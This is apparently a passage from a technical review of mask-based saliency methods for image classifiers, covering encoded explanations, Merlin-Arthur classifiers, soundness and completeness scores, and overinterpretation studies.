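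| Training goal | Fixed classifier | Pool of classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| Deletion, lower probability | 41.2% | 34.0% |
| Deletion, even probabilities | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Preservation and lower probability | 38.0% | 33.8% |
| Preservation and even probabilities | 35.7% | 33.4% |

Combining preservation and deletion helped with both kinds of classifier, which supports Dabkowski and Gal's choice of objective. The pool reduced the error for deletion by 5 to 7 percentage points but made no difference to the error for preservation.

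The preservation masks did change, however. Their average value was 0.11 with a fixed classifier and 0.61 with the pool, and the masks trained with the pool were generally more contiguous. Small masks can be correct, since one seal's face may be enough for the label "seal". But they could also come from the network exploiting the fixed classifier, since it is a single target, and the numbers fit either explanation.

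The classifier's later layers provided the most useful features. With the pool, a masking network that read only the first of five blocks had an error of 71.9%, compared with 35.2% for the last block alone and 33.2% for the last two together. The last block's resolution is only 7×7, so a very coarse grid contained most of the information needed to locate the object.

Filling the removed pixels with generated content didn't improve localisation. With the pool, the error rose from 33.2% to 33.6% with one inpainter and to 38.7% with another, though the second improved the saliency metric from 0.11 to 0.01. Chang and colleagues had found the same trade-off with their strongest inpainter. On-off masks combined with an inpainter also did worse, at 38.1%. Phang and colleagues suggest that an inpainter helps less when the classifier is already learning to handle masked photographs.

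On ImageNet's official validation photographs, the best version with the pool had an error of 35.8%, slightly better than Dabkowski and Gal's 36.9%. The best version for a fixed classifier did worse, at 39.7%, but it worked without a class name, which is harder.

Phang and colleagues point out that a mask trained with a fixed classifier is meant to show what that classifier relies on, while a mask trained with a pool shows what any similar classifier might use. The second kind may therefore be a poor explanation of a particular classifier. For example, if a faulty classifier recognises huskies by the snow, a mask trained with other classifiers may mark the dog and make the fault harder to find.

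They also tested how many training photographs the masking network needs. With ten photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, the error was 38.5%. That is 0.7 percentage points higher than with all the photographs and the same number of training steps, and 2.7 points higher than for the fully trained network. The abstract mentions only the 0.7-point difference.

Training on 10 photographs from each of 1,000 classes (10,000 in total) gave better results than training on 125 from each of 100 classes (12,500 in total), so variety mattered more than quantity. Such a small network probably has little to learn beyond how to turn the classifier's late features into a mask, so training one may be practical even for someone who wants to explain only a few thousand photographs.

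### When the choice of pixels carries the label

Some methods train a selector network, which chooses the pixels to keep, together with a predictor network, which names the class from those pixels. High accuracy is meant to show that the selector found the evidence, but accuracy can be high even when it didn't, because the predictor can learn to infer the class from which pixels were kept rather than from their values.

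Suppose the images are handwritten digits, and every image is black at the same ten positions along the top edge. The selector recognises the digit and keeps just one of these ten pixels, the first for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. Every removed pixel receives a special value, so the predictor can distinguish it from a black one. When the only remaining pixel is in the eighth position, the predictor outputs "7".

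If the selector recognises 97% of the digits, the predictor is right 97% of the time. Yet the visible pixel is black for every digit, so its brightness contains no information about the label. Someone looking at the map would conclude that the classification depends on a black spot near the edge.

Training favours this arrangement. Suppose the objective is the log of the correct digit's probability minus λ for each kept pixel, and that an honest explanation needs 50 pixels while the code needs one. If the predictor assigns the correct digit a probability of 1 in both cases, the honest explanation scores −50λ and the code scores −λ, so the code scores higher for any positive λ.

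If the predictor can't learn the code, it gives each digit a probability of 1/10 when it sees the black pixel, for a score of −2.30 − λ. Keeping no pixels scores −2.30, so the honest explanation scores best if λ is below about 0.046.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021). If the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many input features as classes, then the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor keeps at most one feature. The selector may keep none, because an empty selection can stand for one of the classes.

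A selector can also send more than a label, such as a level of confidence. There are 306,936 ways to choose two pixels out of 784, enough to represent many levels for each digit.

Jethani and colleagues describe a related failure in which the selector uses an input only to choose which others to show. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about the risk of death. The selector can use the blood test to choose the scan, then show the predictor only the scan. The choice of scan still gives the predictor information about the blood test result. In three artificial datasets with such an input, jointly trained methods selected it only 24% to 62% of the time.

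### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to keep the predictor from learning anything from the selector's choices. Their method, REAL-X, trains the predictor on masks that keep each pixel with probability 0.5, regardless of the image. The selector then learns to choose pixels that this predictor can use. A related procedure, EVAL-X, trains a separate network on random masks to evaluate any method's selections.

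The REAL-X paper compares its method on handwritten digits with two existing joint methods, L2X and INVASE, and with BASE-X, a jointly trained version of REAL-X. A network given the whole image was 97.8% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

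L2X kept only one pixel, so its 96.0% almost certainly comes from a code like the one in the example. BASE-X used few or no pixels for some digits, such as 1 and 7. INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit, which Jethani and colleagues attribute to poor optimisation rather than a code.

The 11.4% figure needs some caution because the evaluator was not trained on images with one visible pixel, which may explain some of its failure. The random masks used in training keep about 392 of the 784 pixels, and the number rarely differs from this by more than 40. Jethani and colleagues found that EVAL-X agreed well with separate models trained for each set of inputs, but this check is practical only when there are few possible sets. The main conclusion still holds, since no single pixel could distinguish ten digits with 96% accuracy.

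They also applied the methods to 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X was 75.0% accurate with its own predictor but 54.0% accurate with EVAL-X, which is close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X ranked best, with an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This is good evidence that REAL-X marked medically relevant regions, though radiologists can't tell from a map whether a network used them.

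### What changes with a fixed classifier

A code based on position works only if the predictor can learn it. GoogLeNet was trained before Dabkowski and Gal's masking network existed, so it couldn't learn that a pixel in the eighth position means "7". The proof by Jethani and colleagues therefore doesn't apply to that masking network, the fixed-classifier version of Phang and colleagues, or searches such as Fong and Vedaldi's.

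A mask for a fixed classifier can exploit only the classifier's existing responses. It may do so with a fine pattern, or with a hole whose outline looks like sunglasses. Jethani and colleagues criticise Dabkowski and Gal's method on the grounds that a classifier trained on whole photographs may respond unpredictably to masked ones.

The pool of classifiers is an intermediate case. Its members keep training on masked photographs, so they could learn what the masks' shapes mean. But the masking network doesn't control that training directly, and it has to work with many past versions of the classifier, which should make a shared code harder to establish.

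REAL-X uses a new network as its predictor, so it doesn't simply replace these methods. If the predictor is trained on the true labels, REAL-X shows which pixels are informative about the class in general. The predictor can instead be trained on an existing classifier's labels, but then it only imitates that classifier, and the two may handle a masked photograph differently.

### Defining an encoded explanation

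EVAL-X catches the black pixel because the pixel's value is useless on its own. It is less effective when the selected inputs are informative but the selection is biased. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) demonstrated this with film reviews. One method selected words by how strongly they were associated with the label a model had already predicted, and used nothing else from the model.

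With ten words per review, these selections reached an accuracy of 83.7% under EVAL-X, above the cutoff for detecting encoded explanations. For example, if a model classifies a mixed review as negative, the method can select "dull" and "awful" and leave out "brilliant". An evaluator given only those negative words also predicts a negative review, but the explanation doesn't show how the model weighed the positive and negative words.

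Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers such cases. An explanation encodes the label if, even when the values of the selected inputs are known, the label still depends on which inputs were selected. In the digit example, all ten digits are equally likely given only that a pixel near the edge is black, but the selector's choice of that pixel identifies the digit.

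If an explanation doesn't encode, the visible inputs include all the informative inputs that went into choosing them, so a reader can take the map at face value. Puli and colleagues prove that three existing scores, including EVAL-X and a test that retrains a network on the masked inputs, don't reliably rank such explanations above ones that encode. They propose a score, STRIPE-X, that ranks them correctly.

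*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* applied this method to explanations that a large language model had written for the sentiment of film reviews, and found that they encoded the label even when the prompt asked for explanations that didn't. A selector can therefore encode the label without joint training, as long as it has the label before it chooses the evidence.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

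Another way to discourage codes is to add an opponent that tries to misuse them. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) does this for a classifier called Arthur. Merlin selects part of an image to help Arthur find the correct class, while Morgana, the opponent, selects part of an image to make Arthur give the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which of them made the selection and may answer "Don't know!".

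Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and every image contains both sea and sky. Merlin could send the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur could learn this code. But then Morgana can send the sky from an image of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid such mistakes, Arthur has to answer "Don't know!" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send the boat or the island itself.

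Two error rates describe the result. The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to give the correct class for Merlin's selection, and the soundness error ε_s is how often Morgana gets a wrong class. Each is taken for whichever class is worse. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound the precision of Merlin's selections, which is the probability that another image containing the same selected part belongs to the same class:

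precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B).

Here α measures Morgana's success relative to Merlin's, and B is the ratio of the two class sizes. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) points out that the error rates are easy to estimate on test data, while precision isn't.

The remaining quantity, κ, accounts for datasets in which a code can escape detection. In one such dataset, where κ is 6, the first class contains six images with a different fish in each and one image with six different fruits. The second class contains six images with one of those fruits each and one image with all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so none of them identifies the class. Yet Merlin and Arthur can use "fish" for the first class and "fruit" for the second and be right for 12 of the 14 images. Morgana can exploit this only in the two images with six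 objects.

If ε_c is 0.10, ε_s is 0.05 and α and B are 1, the guaranteed precision is 85% for κ = 1 but only 65% for κ = 6. Nobody can yet calculate κ for a realistic set of photographs. If Merlin can select any combination of pixels, the known upper limit on κ grows exponentially with the size of the image. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ is small in practice, partly because Merlin would find it hard to discover such a code. On pairs of handwritten digits, the guaranteed precision computed under this assumption stayed below the measured precision, though it was far below it for small masks.

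They also tested whether the method prevents a classifier from deliberately hiding what it uses. On census data, they trained Arthur to accept only men, allowed Merlin to reveal one fact about each person and penalised him for revealing the person's sex. Without Morgana's influence, Merlin sent "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so the discrimination continued but stayed hidden. When they required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin revealed the person's sex again. A stronger penalty made him hide it, but accuracy then fell to 45%, so the discrimination no longer worked.

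This protection can fail when the data contain close substitutes for a feature. In the census data, marital status and relationship are correlated with sex, so Merlin could use them to pass on a person's sex when those features were available. The proof also covers only two classes, and an auditor needs a Morgana about as capable as Merlin.

Arthur has to train with Merlin and Morgana, so the method produces a new classifier and doesn't explain an existing one. The bound could in principle be calculated for an ordinary classifier, but it may guarantee nothing useful. In the tests by Wagner and colleagues, an unrestricted search for a full-size mask produced the least likely class for every photograph. If Morgana were equally successful, ε_s would be 1. With ε_c at 0 and the other quantities at 1, the guaranteed precision would then be 50%, which is no better than guessing between two equally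 common classes.

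## Testing whether a mask explains the prediction

Morgana's role suggests testing explanations of an ordinary classifier by checking whether the same method can also find a mask that makes the classifier give a wrong label. The usual check is only whether the classifier still gives its original label when the marked pixels are kept and the rest are replaced. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) argue in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods* that passing this check proves little. The positions of the replaced pixels can influence the output, and another mask may make the classifier give another label.

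One example is a small photograph of a bird from CIFAR-10. The classifier gave "bird" a probability of at least 0.99 and "frog" a probability of at most 0.00001. A mask optimised for "bird" had an insertion score of 0.90, but a mask optimised for "frog" still scored 0.71, even though the search used a total variation (TV) penalty. For a photograph of a ship, a mask optimised for "cat" reached 0.18.

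The frog mask nearly passes the usual check, since its pixels do make the classifier favour "frog". But the classifier never classified the photograph as a frog, so there is no such prediction for the mask to explain. A bird mask found in the same way might be just as irrelevant to the original prediction.

### Completeness and soundness

In logic, a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it can't prove any false ones. Gupta and colleagues apply this to statements of the form "according to the classifier, this photograph shows a desk". The map is the proof, and the statement's truth is measured by f, the probability the classifier assigns to the label when given the original photograph.

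To measure the strength of the proof, they compute the map's insertion score for the label, g, starting from a grey image instead of a blurred one. The two scores for a label are

completeness = min(max(g, ε₁) / f, 1),

soundness = min(max(f, ε₂) / g, 1).

Completeness drops when g is lower than f, meaning the map supports the label less strongly than the classifier did, and soundness drops when g is higher. For each photograph, Gupta and colleagues take the worst score over the labels, then average these scores over the photographs. A method therefore has to produce a map for every label, including labels the classifier rejects.

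The small constants ε₁ and ε₂ keep negligible probabilities from dominating, but they also change the scores. With ε₂ at 0.001, the soundness of the frog mask is 0.001/0.71, or about 0.0014. With ε₂ at 0.1, which Gupta and colleagues use in some tests, it is about 0.14. Soundness scores from tests with different constants therefore aren't comparable.

A photograph of a desk shows how the two scores work together. The classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. Gupta and colleagues compared two of their own masks, which differed only in the weight of the TV penalty, with the mask from Phang and colleagues' masking network. They considered only the labels "desk" and "desktop computer" and set both thresholds to zero.

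| Mask | g for "desk" | g for "desktop computer" | Worst completeness | Worst soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV weight 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| TV weight 0.001 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Masking network | 0.43 | about 0.08 | 0.58 | 1 |

For "desk", the mask with the weaker penalty has the highest insertion score, so it would win an ordinary comparison. But the same settings give "desktop computer" a g of 0.29, more than twice the classifier's 0.13, so the soundness is 0.13/0.29, or about 0.44. The stronger penalty lowers g for "desk" by only 0.05 and brings g for "desktop computer" close to 0.13.

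### The same search at two resolutions

Gupta and colleagues' masks come from a preservation search that replaces the removed pixels with those of a randomly chosen training photograph. It minimises

average over replacements of −log f(e) + λ_TV·TV(m) + λ₁·Σm,

where e is the edited image. The search takes 2,000 steps and draws ten new photographs at each one. The marked pixels must therefore support the label against whatever another photograph happens to show.

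They ran this search on 1,000 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with the same ResNet50 for every method. The default mask was 56×56, enlarged fourfold, with a TV weight of 0.01. Lower scores are better for deletion and the saliency metric, and higher scores are better for the rest.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Saliency metric | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
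| 56×56 mask | 0.50 | 0.74 | −0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 224×224 mask | 0.49 | 0.77 | −1.18 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| 56×56, TV weight 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.80 | −1.01 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 56×56, grey replacement | 0.46 | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Phang and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.75 | −0.27 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| iGOS++ | 0.37 | 0.68 | −0.36 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Fong and Vedaldi | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Random map | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.35 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
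| Blob in the centre | 0.66 | 0.74 | −0.97 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Changing only the resolution, from 56×56 to 224×224, reduced soundness from 0.84 to 0.58. All the other scores improved slightly, so a researcher who relied on them would choose the full-size mask. Weakening the TV penalty had a similar effect, reducing soundness to 0.65. The resolution comparison is the most direct evidence that it is easier to justify labels the classifier rejects with a full-size mask.

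The older scores are also weak evidence because masks that ignore both the photograph and the classifier can score well on them. A fixed blob in the centre of the image matched the default mask on insertion and beat it on the saliency metric, and the random map beat the default mask on deletion. Objects in Imagenette are usually central. When Gupta and colleagues cropped the photographs to a random corner, the blob's insertion score fell to 0.62, but their own method scored only 0.64.

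The random map had a soundness of 0.69, higher than the full-size mask's but well below 1. The map is not chosen to support any label, so some of the shortfall must come from how the classifier responds to partly grey images. Soundness therefore reflects the bias caused by masking as well as false evidence created by a search.

A second experiment, with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, varied mask size and the TV penalty separately. It compared only the two most likely labels and set ε₂ to 0.1.

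| Mask | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| 224×224, no TV penalty | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| 56×56, no TV penalty | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| 224×224, TV weight 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 56×56, TV weight 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Each protection improved soundness on its own, but the penalty improved it much more than the coarse grid did. With the penalty, the coarse grid added only 0.05 to soundness, compared with 0.26 on Imagenette. The ImageNet test ignored 998 labels and used a more lenient threshold, which may hide much of the damage a full-size mask does. Here the two protections together lowered completeness from 0.97 to 0.71, though Gupta and colleagues describe the loss of completeness as small.

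On CIFAR-10, they also used the worst label to score their masks made with different TV weights. Soundness rose from 0.10 without the TV penalty to 0.19 with the strongest one, while completeness fell from 0.99 to 0.80. Because ε₂ was 0.1, 0.10 was the lowest possible soundness for a label with negligible probability. An average at this minimum means the search could find a mask that made the classifier nearly certain of some wrong label for practically every image. Most of the problem remained even with the strongest penalty they tried, since soundness was still close to the minimum.

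### A theorem about contiguous masks

People often justify the TV penalty by saying that smooth masks look more natural. Gupta and colleagues prove that a similar constraint can produce soundness in a case where looks don't matter. A linear classifier adds up the contributions w_i·x_i of d inputs and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. A mask keeps a set S of inputs and sets the others to zero, so it supports the label a if

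a·Σ w_i·x_i > 0, with the sum running over S.

Suppose the eight contributions are 2, −1, 2, −1, 1, −1, 2 and −1. They add up to 3, so the label is +1. If a mask may keep any four inputs, it can keep the four −1s, and the classifier then outputs −1. If the four inputs must be neighbours, the possible totals are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so no such mask supports the wrong label. A mask that keeps three neighbouring inputs can still support it, because the run −1, 1, −1 adds up to −1.

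The theorem generalises this example. It assumes that w and x each have length 1, that no single entry of either is unusually large, and that the correct label y wins by a margin of at least γ, meaning y·Σ w_i·x_i ≥ γ over all inputs. If one shuffles the inputs at random, then with probability at least 1 − δ for each statement,

- some run of neighbouring inputs with a length of order (1/γ²)·log(1/δ) supports the correct label;
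- no run with a length of order (1/γ²)·log(d/δ) supports the wrong one.

A mask that keeps a single run changes value at most twice, so its TV is at most 2. The proof relies on shuffling, which turns each run into a random sample of the contributions. A long sample almost always has an average close to the overall average, which favours the correct label. The chance that a run of length L favours the wrong label shrinks like exp(−c·γ²·L), where c is a constant. There are at most d runs of a given length, so a modest increase in L makes it unlikely that any of them favours the wrong label. Averaging over 8×8 blocks helped for the same reason in the worked example with random gains.

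The theorem can't be used to choose a mask size for a photograph, because it doesn't specify its constants and covers only linear classifiers. The pixels of a photograph also aren't shuffled, so real evidence for another label can be concentrated in one place. For example, if a zebra is standing beside an elephant, a contiguous mask can select the zebra.

The example also shows that a mask can be unsound without introducing false evidence. The four −1s are real inputs that count against the label +1, but the mask is misleading because it leaves out every input that supports +1.

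### One mask for every label

Phang and colleagues' masking network had a soundness of 0.84 on Imagenette, as high as Gupta and colleagues' default mask. But the network receives no class name, so it returns the same mask for every label, and a mask made for the most likely label rarely supports another. Gupta and colleagues call this "cheating", though they note that it can be unintentional. When they reused the correct label's mask for every label in their own method, soundness rose sharply and completeness did not fall.

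Completeness did not detect the trick because any map gets a completeness of 1 for a label whose probability is below the threshold ε₁. When the classifier is very confident about a photograph, every label except the top one falls below that threshold. Gupta and colleagues therefore computed completeness over only the other labels, using photographs whose second most likely label had a probability of at least 0.01. The masking network and their own reused masks both scored badly.

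In example photographs with both elephants and zebras, Phang and colleagues' masks for the two labels are identical and contain both animals, while Gupta and colleagues' masks separate them. The separate masks are more useful, but the soundness score can penalise them. Suppose a classifier gives "elephant" 0.95 and "zebra" 0.04, and a mask that reveals only the zebra has a g of 0.60 for "zebra". Its soundness is 0.04/0.60, or about 0.07, even though the photograph does contain a zebra. Gupta and colleagues leave the extension to photographs with several correct labels as an open question.

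The researchers recommend using the two scores, alongside other tests, to check a method while designing it. They warn against treating the scores as proof that an explanation is safe to rely on. One of the other tests is to randomise the classifier's last layer. This made their maps look less coherent, as expected if the maps depend on what the classifier has learned, though the researchers judged this only by eye.

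### Are artefacts errors?

Fong and Vedaldi say that artefacts are informative because they explain part of the network's behaviour, and that describing them is an interesting problem in itself. But they object that this behaviour is unrepresentative of normal use. They also concede that not all artefacts look unnatural.

Gupta and colleagues doubt that a mask's appearance matters at all. What looks like an artefact to a person may be relevant to the classifier's decision, so a mask can't be judged wrong because it is ugly. Like Fong and Vedaldi, they use a coarse grid and a total variation (TV) penalty, but they justify both by their effect on soundness.

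The two positions would lead to different verdicts on some masks. A scattered mask from a method with good soundness should satisfy Gupta and colleagues, but Fong and Vedaldi would distrust it if its effect depended on fine detail. A smooth, natural-looking mask from a method that can also justify wrong labels should worry Gupta and colleagues more than it worries Fong and Vedaldi.

Both sides accept that the classifier responds to the edited image as measured, but they dispute how much that response reveals about the original photograph. In the frog example, it reveals little about the original label, because the classifier predicted "bird" with near-certainty and the response to the frog mask played no visible part in that prediction. Other strange-looking masks could still be relevant, because a classifier might normally rely on patterns that people can't interpret.

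### Meaningless pixels that keep the label

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, argue that classifiers do exactly this. They say that a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to people. To find such regions, they look for a small set of pixels S that keeps the predicted class above a chosen probability when every other pixel has the average value of the training images:

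f(image showing only S) ≥ τ.

For a CIFAR-10 image, the search starts with all 1,024 pixels visible. At each step, it tests every remaining pixel and hides the one whose removal leaves the probability highest. Once all the pixels are hidden, it restores them in reverse order until the probability reaches τ. The result is a full-size, on-off mask with no smoothness constraint.

This takes about 525,000 runs of the classifier for a CIFAR-10 image and would take about 4 billion for a 299×299 ImageNet photograph. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues therefore rank the pixels by the gradient with respect to the mask and hide 100 at a time.

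On CIFAR-10, roughly 25 pixels, or about 2% to 3% of the image, were enough on average to reach a probability of 99%. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the photograph to reach 90%. The pixels were often outside the object. For "pizza" they traced the plate and the table, for "giant panda" they included bamboo, and for "traffic light" they were in the sky.

Four people classified 100 CIFAR-10 images with 5% of the pixels visible and got 19.2% right, compared with 10% for guessing. They got 40.0% right with 30% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them. Carter and colleagues also checked whether the networks were simply overconfident. After they corrected a ResNet18's probabilities to match its accuracy, the average set of pixels grew only from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image.

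To test whether the pixel sets contain real patterns, they kept the top-ranked 5% of pixels in every CIFAR-10 image, set the rest to zero, and trained and tested new networks on the resulting images. As a control, they did the same with 5% of pixels chosen at random. The table shows test accuracy.

| Network | Trained and tested on full images | Same network, selected 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
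|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The new networks did almost as well with 5% of the pixels as ordinary networks did with whole images. Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels contain statistical patterns that hold for new images, so a network could learn to depend on them and still score highly on the benchmark. They distinguish this from adversarial examples because the visible pixels are unaltered.

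An argument by Carter and colleagues bears on the dispute over artefacts. If a classifier relies on nonsensical patterns, they say, a faithful explanation should show those patterns. A method that favours natural-looking masks could mislead people into thinking that the classifier works as intended.

### Do the pixels contain the label, or does the selection?

The retraining result could also be explained by the new network inferring the earlier network's prediction from which pixels were selected, as in the digit example where the position of one black pixel revealed the class. The earlier network had access to the whole image when it selected the pixels in both the training and the test images, and it selected them to support its own prediction.

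As a precaution, Carter and colleagues had the search support the first network's predicted class rather than the true label, so the selection couldn't reveal the right answer when that network was wrong. But the selection can still pass on the network's prediction, which is right more than 90% of the time.

Their figures suggest that this happened. They also trained networks on pixels selected by a different kind of network. A ResNet20 reaches 92.5% accuracy on full images, but it reached 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels selected by a ResNet18, close to the ResNet18's own accuracy. A ResNet18 normally reaches 95.2%, but it reached only 92.5% when trained on a ResNet20's selection. In all six such pairings, accuracy stayed within about 1.3 percentage points of the selecting network's accuracy on its own selection. It is hard to see how hiding 95% of an image could make a ResNet20 more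 accurate unless the choice of pixels conveyed information about the ResNet18's prediction.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage much as Puli and colleagues define encoding. A network trained on random selections of pixels, as in EVAL-X, could in principle test for leakage here. If the selected pixels did not leak the label, that network should predict the class from them as accurately as Carter and colleagues' new networks did.

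A related problem may explain an odd result on ImageNet. The table shows the top-1 and top-5 accuracy of networks trained and tested on a tenth of the pixels.

| Network | Pixels | Top label correct | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Selected 10% | 71.4% | 83.7% |
| Inception v3 | Random 10% | 64.5% | 85.4% |
| ResNet50 | Selected 10% | 65.7% | 80.5% |
| ResNet50 | Random 10% | 55.7% | 79.1% |

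For Inception v3, random pixels gave the better top-five accuracy. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that an explanation made for the predicted class can leave out evidence for other classes and so make the prediction look more certain than it is. Such a selection would help a new network guess the first network's top label but not the alternatives, which is the pattern in the table.

The ImageNet result is also less surprising than it sounds, because a network can reach most of the accuracy without a specially selected pattern of pixels. A tenth of a 299×299 photograph is about 8,900 pixels, roughly as many as in a 95×95 picture. Spread at random across the photograph, these pixels give the network a coarse view of the whole scene.

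One proposed way to prevent leaks is to fill the gaps with plausible content, but the filled images can still differ statistically from real ones. *Hide&Seek* (2026) argues that if the replacements follow the distribution of the missing pixels given the visible ones, the filled images match real ones statistically, so a network can't be used to detect which pixels the selector kept. This argument treats the kept set as fixed, but a selector chooses it based on the image. Suppose an image has two independent pixels, each white half the time, and the selector keeps the first if it is white and the second otherwise. After filling, the first pixel is white 75% of the time, compared with 50% in real images.

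### What overinterpretation implies for masks

Even if the selection explains much of the retraining result, the original classifiers labeled the sparse images with confidence. But they may not depend on the same pixels when they classify the whole photograph.

Carter and colleagues' search has the same freedom as other full-size masks. It leaves the visible pixels unaltered and sets all the others to a single value, choosing which ones to change by their effect on the class probability. On average, the classifiers were slightly more confident about the selected 5% of pixels than about the full images. This result is expected if the search removes evidence against a label and exploits the pattern of gaps, so the contrast with adversarial examples is weaker than Carter and colleagues suggest.

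Carter and colleagues' transfer test supports the same conclusion. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from different starting weights, reached only 25.8% on those pixels. They infer that each network relies on different patterns. The search may also have found quirks that matter little on full images, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations. They searched only for pixels that support the predicted class. Running the same search for wrong labels would show how easily it can find support for a label the classifier rejects.

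The search method also affects where the selected pixels lie. On CIFAR-10, the pixels selected for ResNet20 clustered along the bottom edge of the image because of how the search broke ties. When Carter and colleagues broke ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. Their gradient-based search tended to select pixels near the edges on the same dataset. They used that search on ImageNet, so the concentration of pixels along the borders of photographs is weak evidence that Inception v3 relies on backgrounds.

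The size of the sets may be more informative. At every probability threshold, the three CIFAR-10 networks needed fewer pixels for images they misclassified than for images they classified correctly, even though they were less confident about the misclassified images. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that overinterpretation contributes to real mistakes.

Averaging the outputs of several networks enlarged the sets, and so did hiding a random 20% of the pixels during training and testing. Hiding pixels lowered a ResNet18's accuracy from 95.2% to 94.2% but raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 75.1% to 80.4%. The gain on corrupted images is useful whatever the masks mean, but larger sets aren't necessarily more meaningful. People recognised more when they saw more of the same image, but that doesn't show that a network that needs 6% of an image uses better evidence than one that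 needs 3%.

### Adversarially trained and recent classifiers

Carter and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand adversarial changes, which might be expected to resist such searches, and again found sparse pixel sets that looked meaningless. They found them for a vision transformer on ImageNet too. In both cases they report only example images, without the retraining or transfer tests, so the evidence shows that the effect can occur in these networks but not how common it is.

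In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) measured sufficient pixel sets for 15 networks, some older and some more recent, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their search hides combinations of large blocks, divides the useful blocks into smaller ones and repeats this from different starting divisions. It then restores the highest-ranked pixels until the network gives the original label again, at any level of confidence.

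The largest network, EVA Giant, needed 5.4% of the image on average, compared with 9.9% for a ViT Large, about 14% for a ResNet152 and 23% to 25% for the Inception networks. Kelly and colleagues suggest that the small sets may indicate overfitting and call the large networks "myopic". But they also say that a small set indicates robustness to unnatural masked images. EVA's developers pretrained it on images with hidden regions, so it may simply cope well with missing pixels. EVA Giant was also more accurate, at 89.4% compared with 80% to 84% for the Inception networks.

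The sets for different networks overlapped little. On a scale from 0 (no shared pixels) to 1 (identical sets), the averages ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, partly because the sets differed in size. A set covering 5.4% of an image can score at most about 0.38 against one covering 23%, even if the larger set contains all of it. In one photograph, a ConvNeXt and an EVA network had very similar sets but different labels, "television" and "home theater".

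Kelly and colleagues found that a wrong label needed a larger set of pixels than a correct one, by 2.6 percentage points of the image's area, which is the opposite of what Carter and colleagues found. The results may differ because Carter and colleagues compared only images that the network had labelled with at least a chosen confidence, while Kelly and colleagues included uncertain predictions, which a small loss of evidence can overturn. The size of a pixel set is therefore not yet a reliable sign of a mistake.

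A single set also understates the evidence available to a classifier. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) divides each photograph into segments and finds several separate groups of segments that each keep the label. In photographs that a ResNet-101 labelled "Egyptian cat", it found between three and six such groups, often containing an eye or an ear. Like Carter and colleagues' search, this one looks for parts of the image that are enough to keep the label, but with a few segments to choose from instead of thousands of pixels, it returns recognisable parts of a cat.

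Full-size masks for recent networks can also look orderly. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) optimises one value per pixel without a TV penalty. Its method, SEAMS, rescales the mask values to a learned average and caps them at 1, so raising one value lowers the others. It replaces removed pixels with a mix of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. At each step it also crops, rotates and recolours the edited image, which should disrupt patterns that depend on exact alignment.

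Trędowicz and colleagues report compact masks for vision transformers and ConvNeXt networks. The masks change little between random starts and have competitive insertion and deletion scores. Different networks again needed different regions. Insertion and deletion scores can't establish soundness, though, because a full-size mask improved both in Gupta and colleagues' comparison while making soundness worse.
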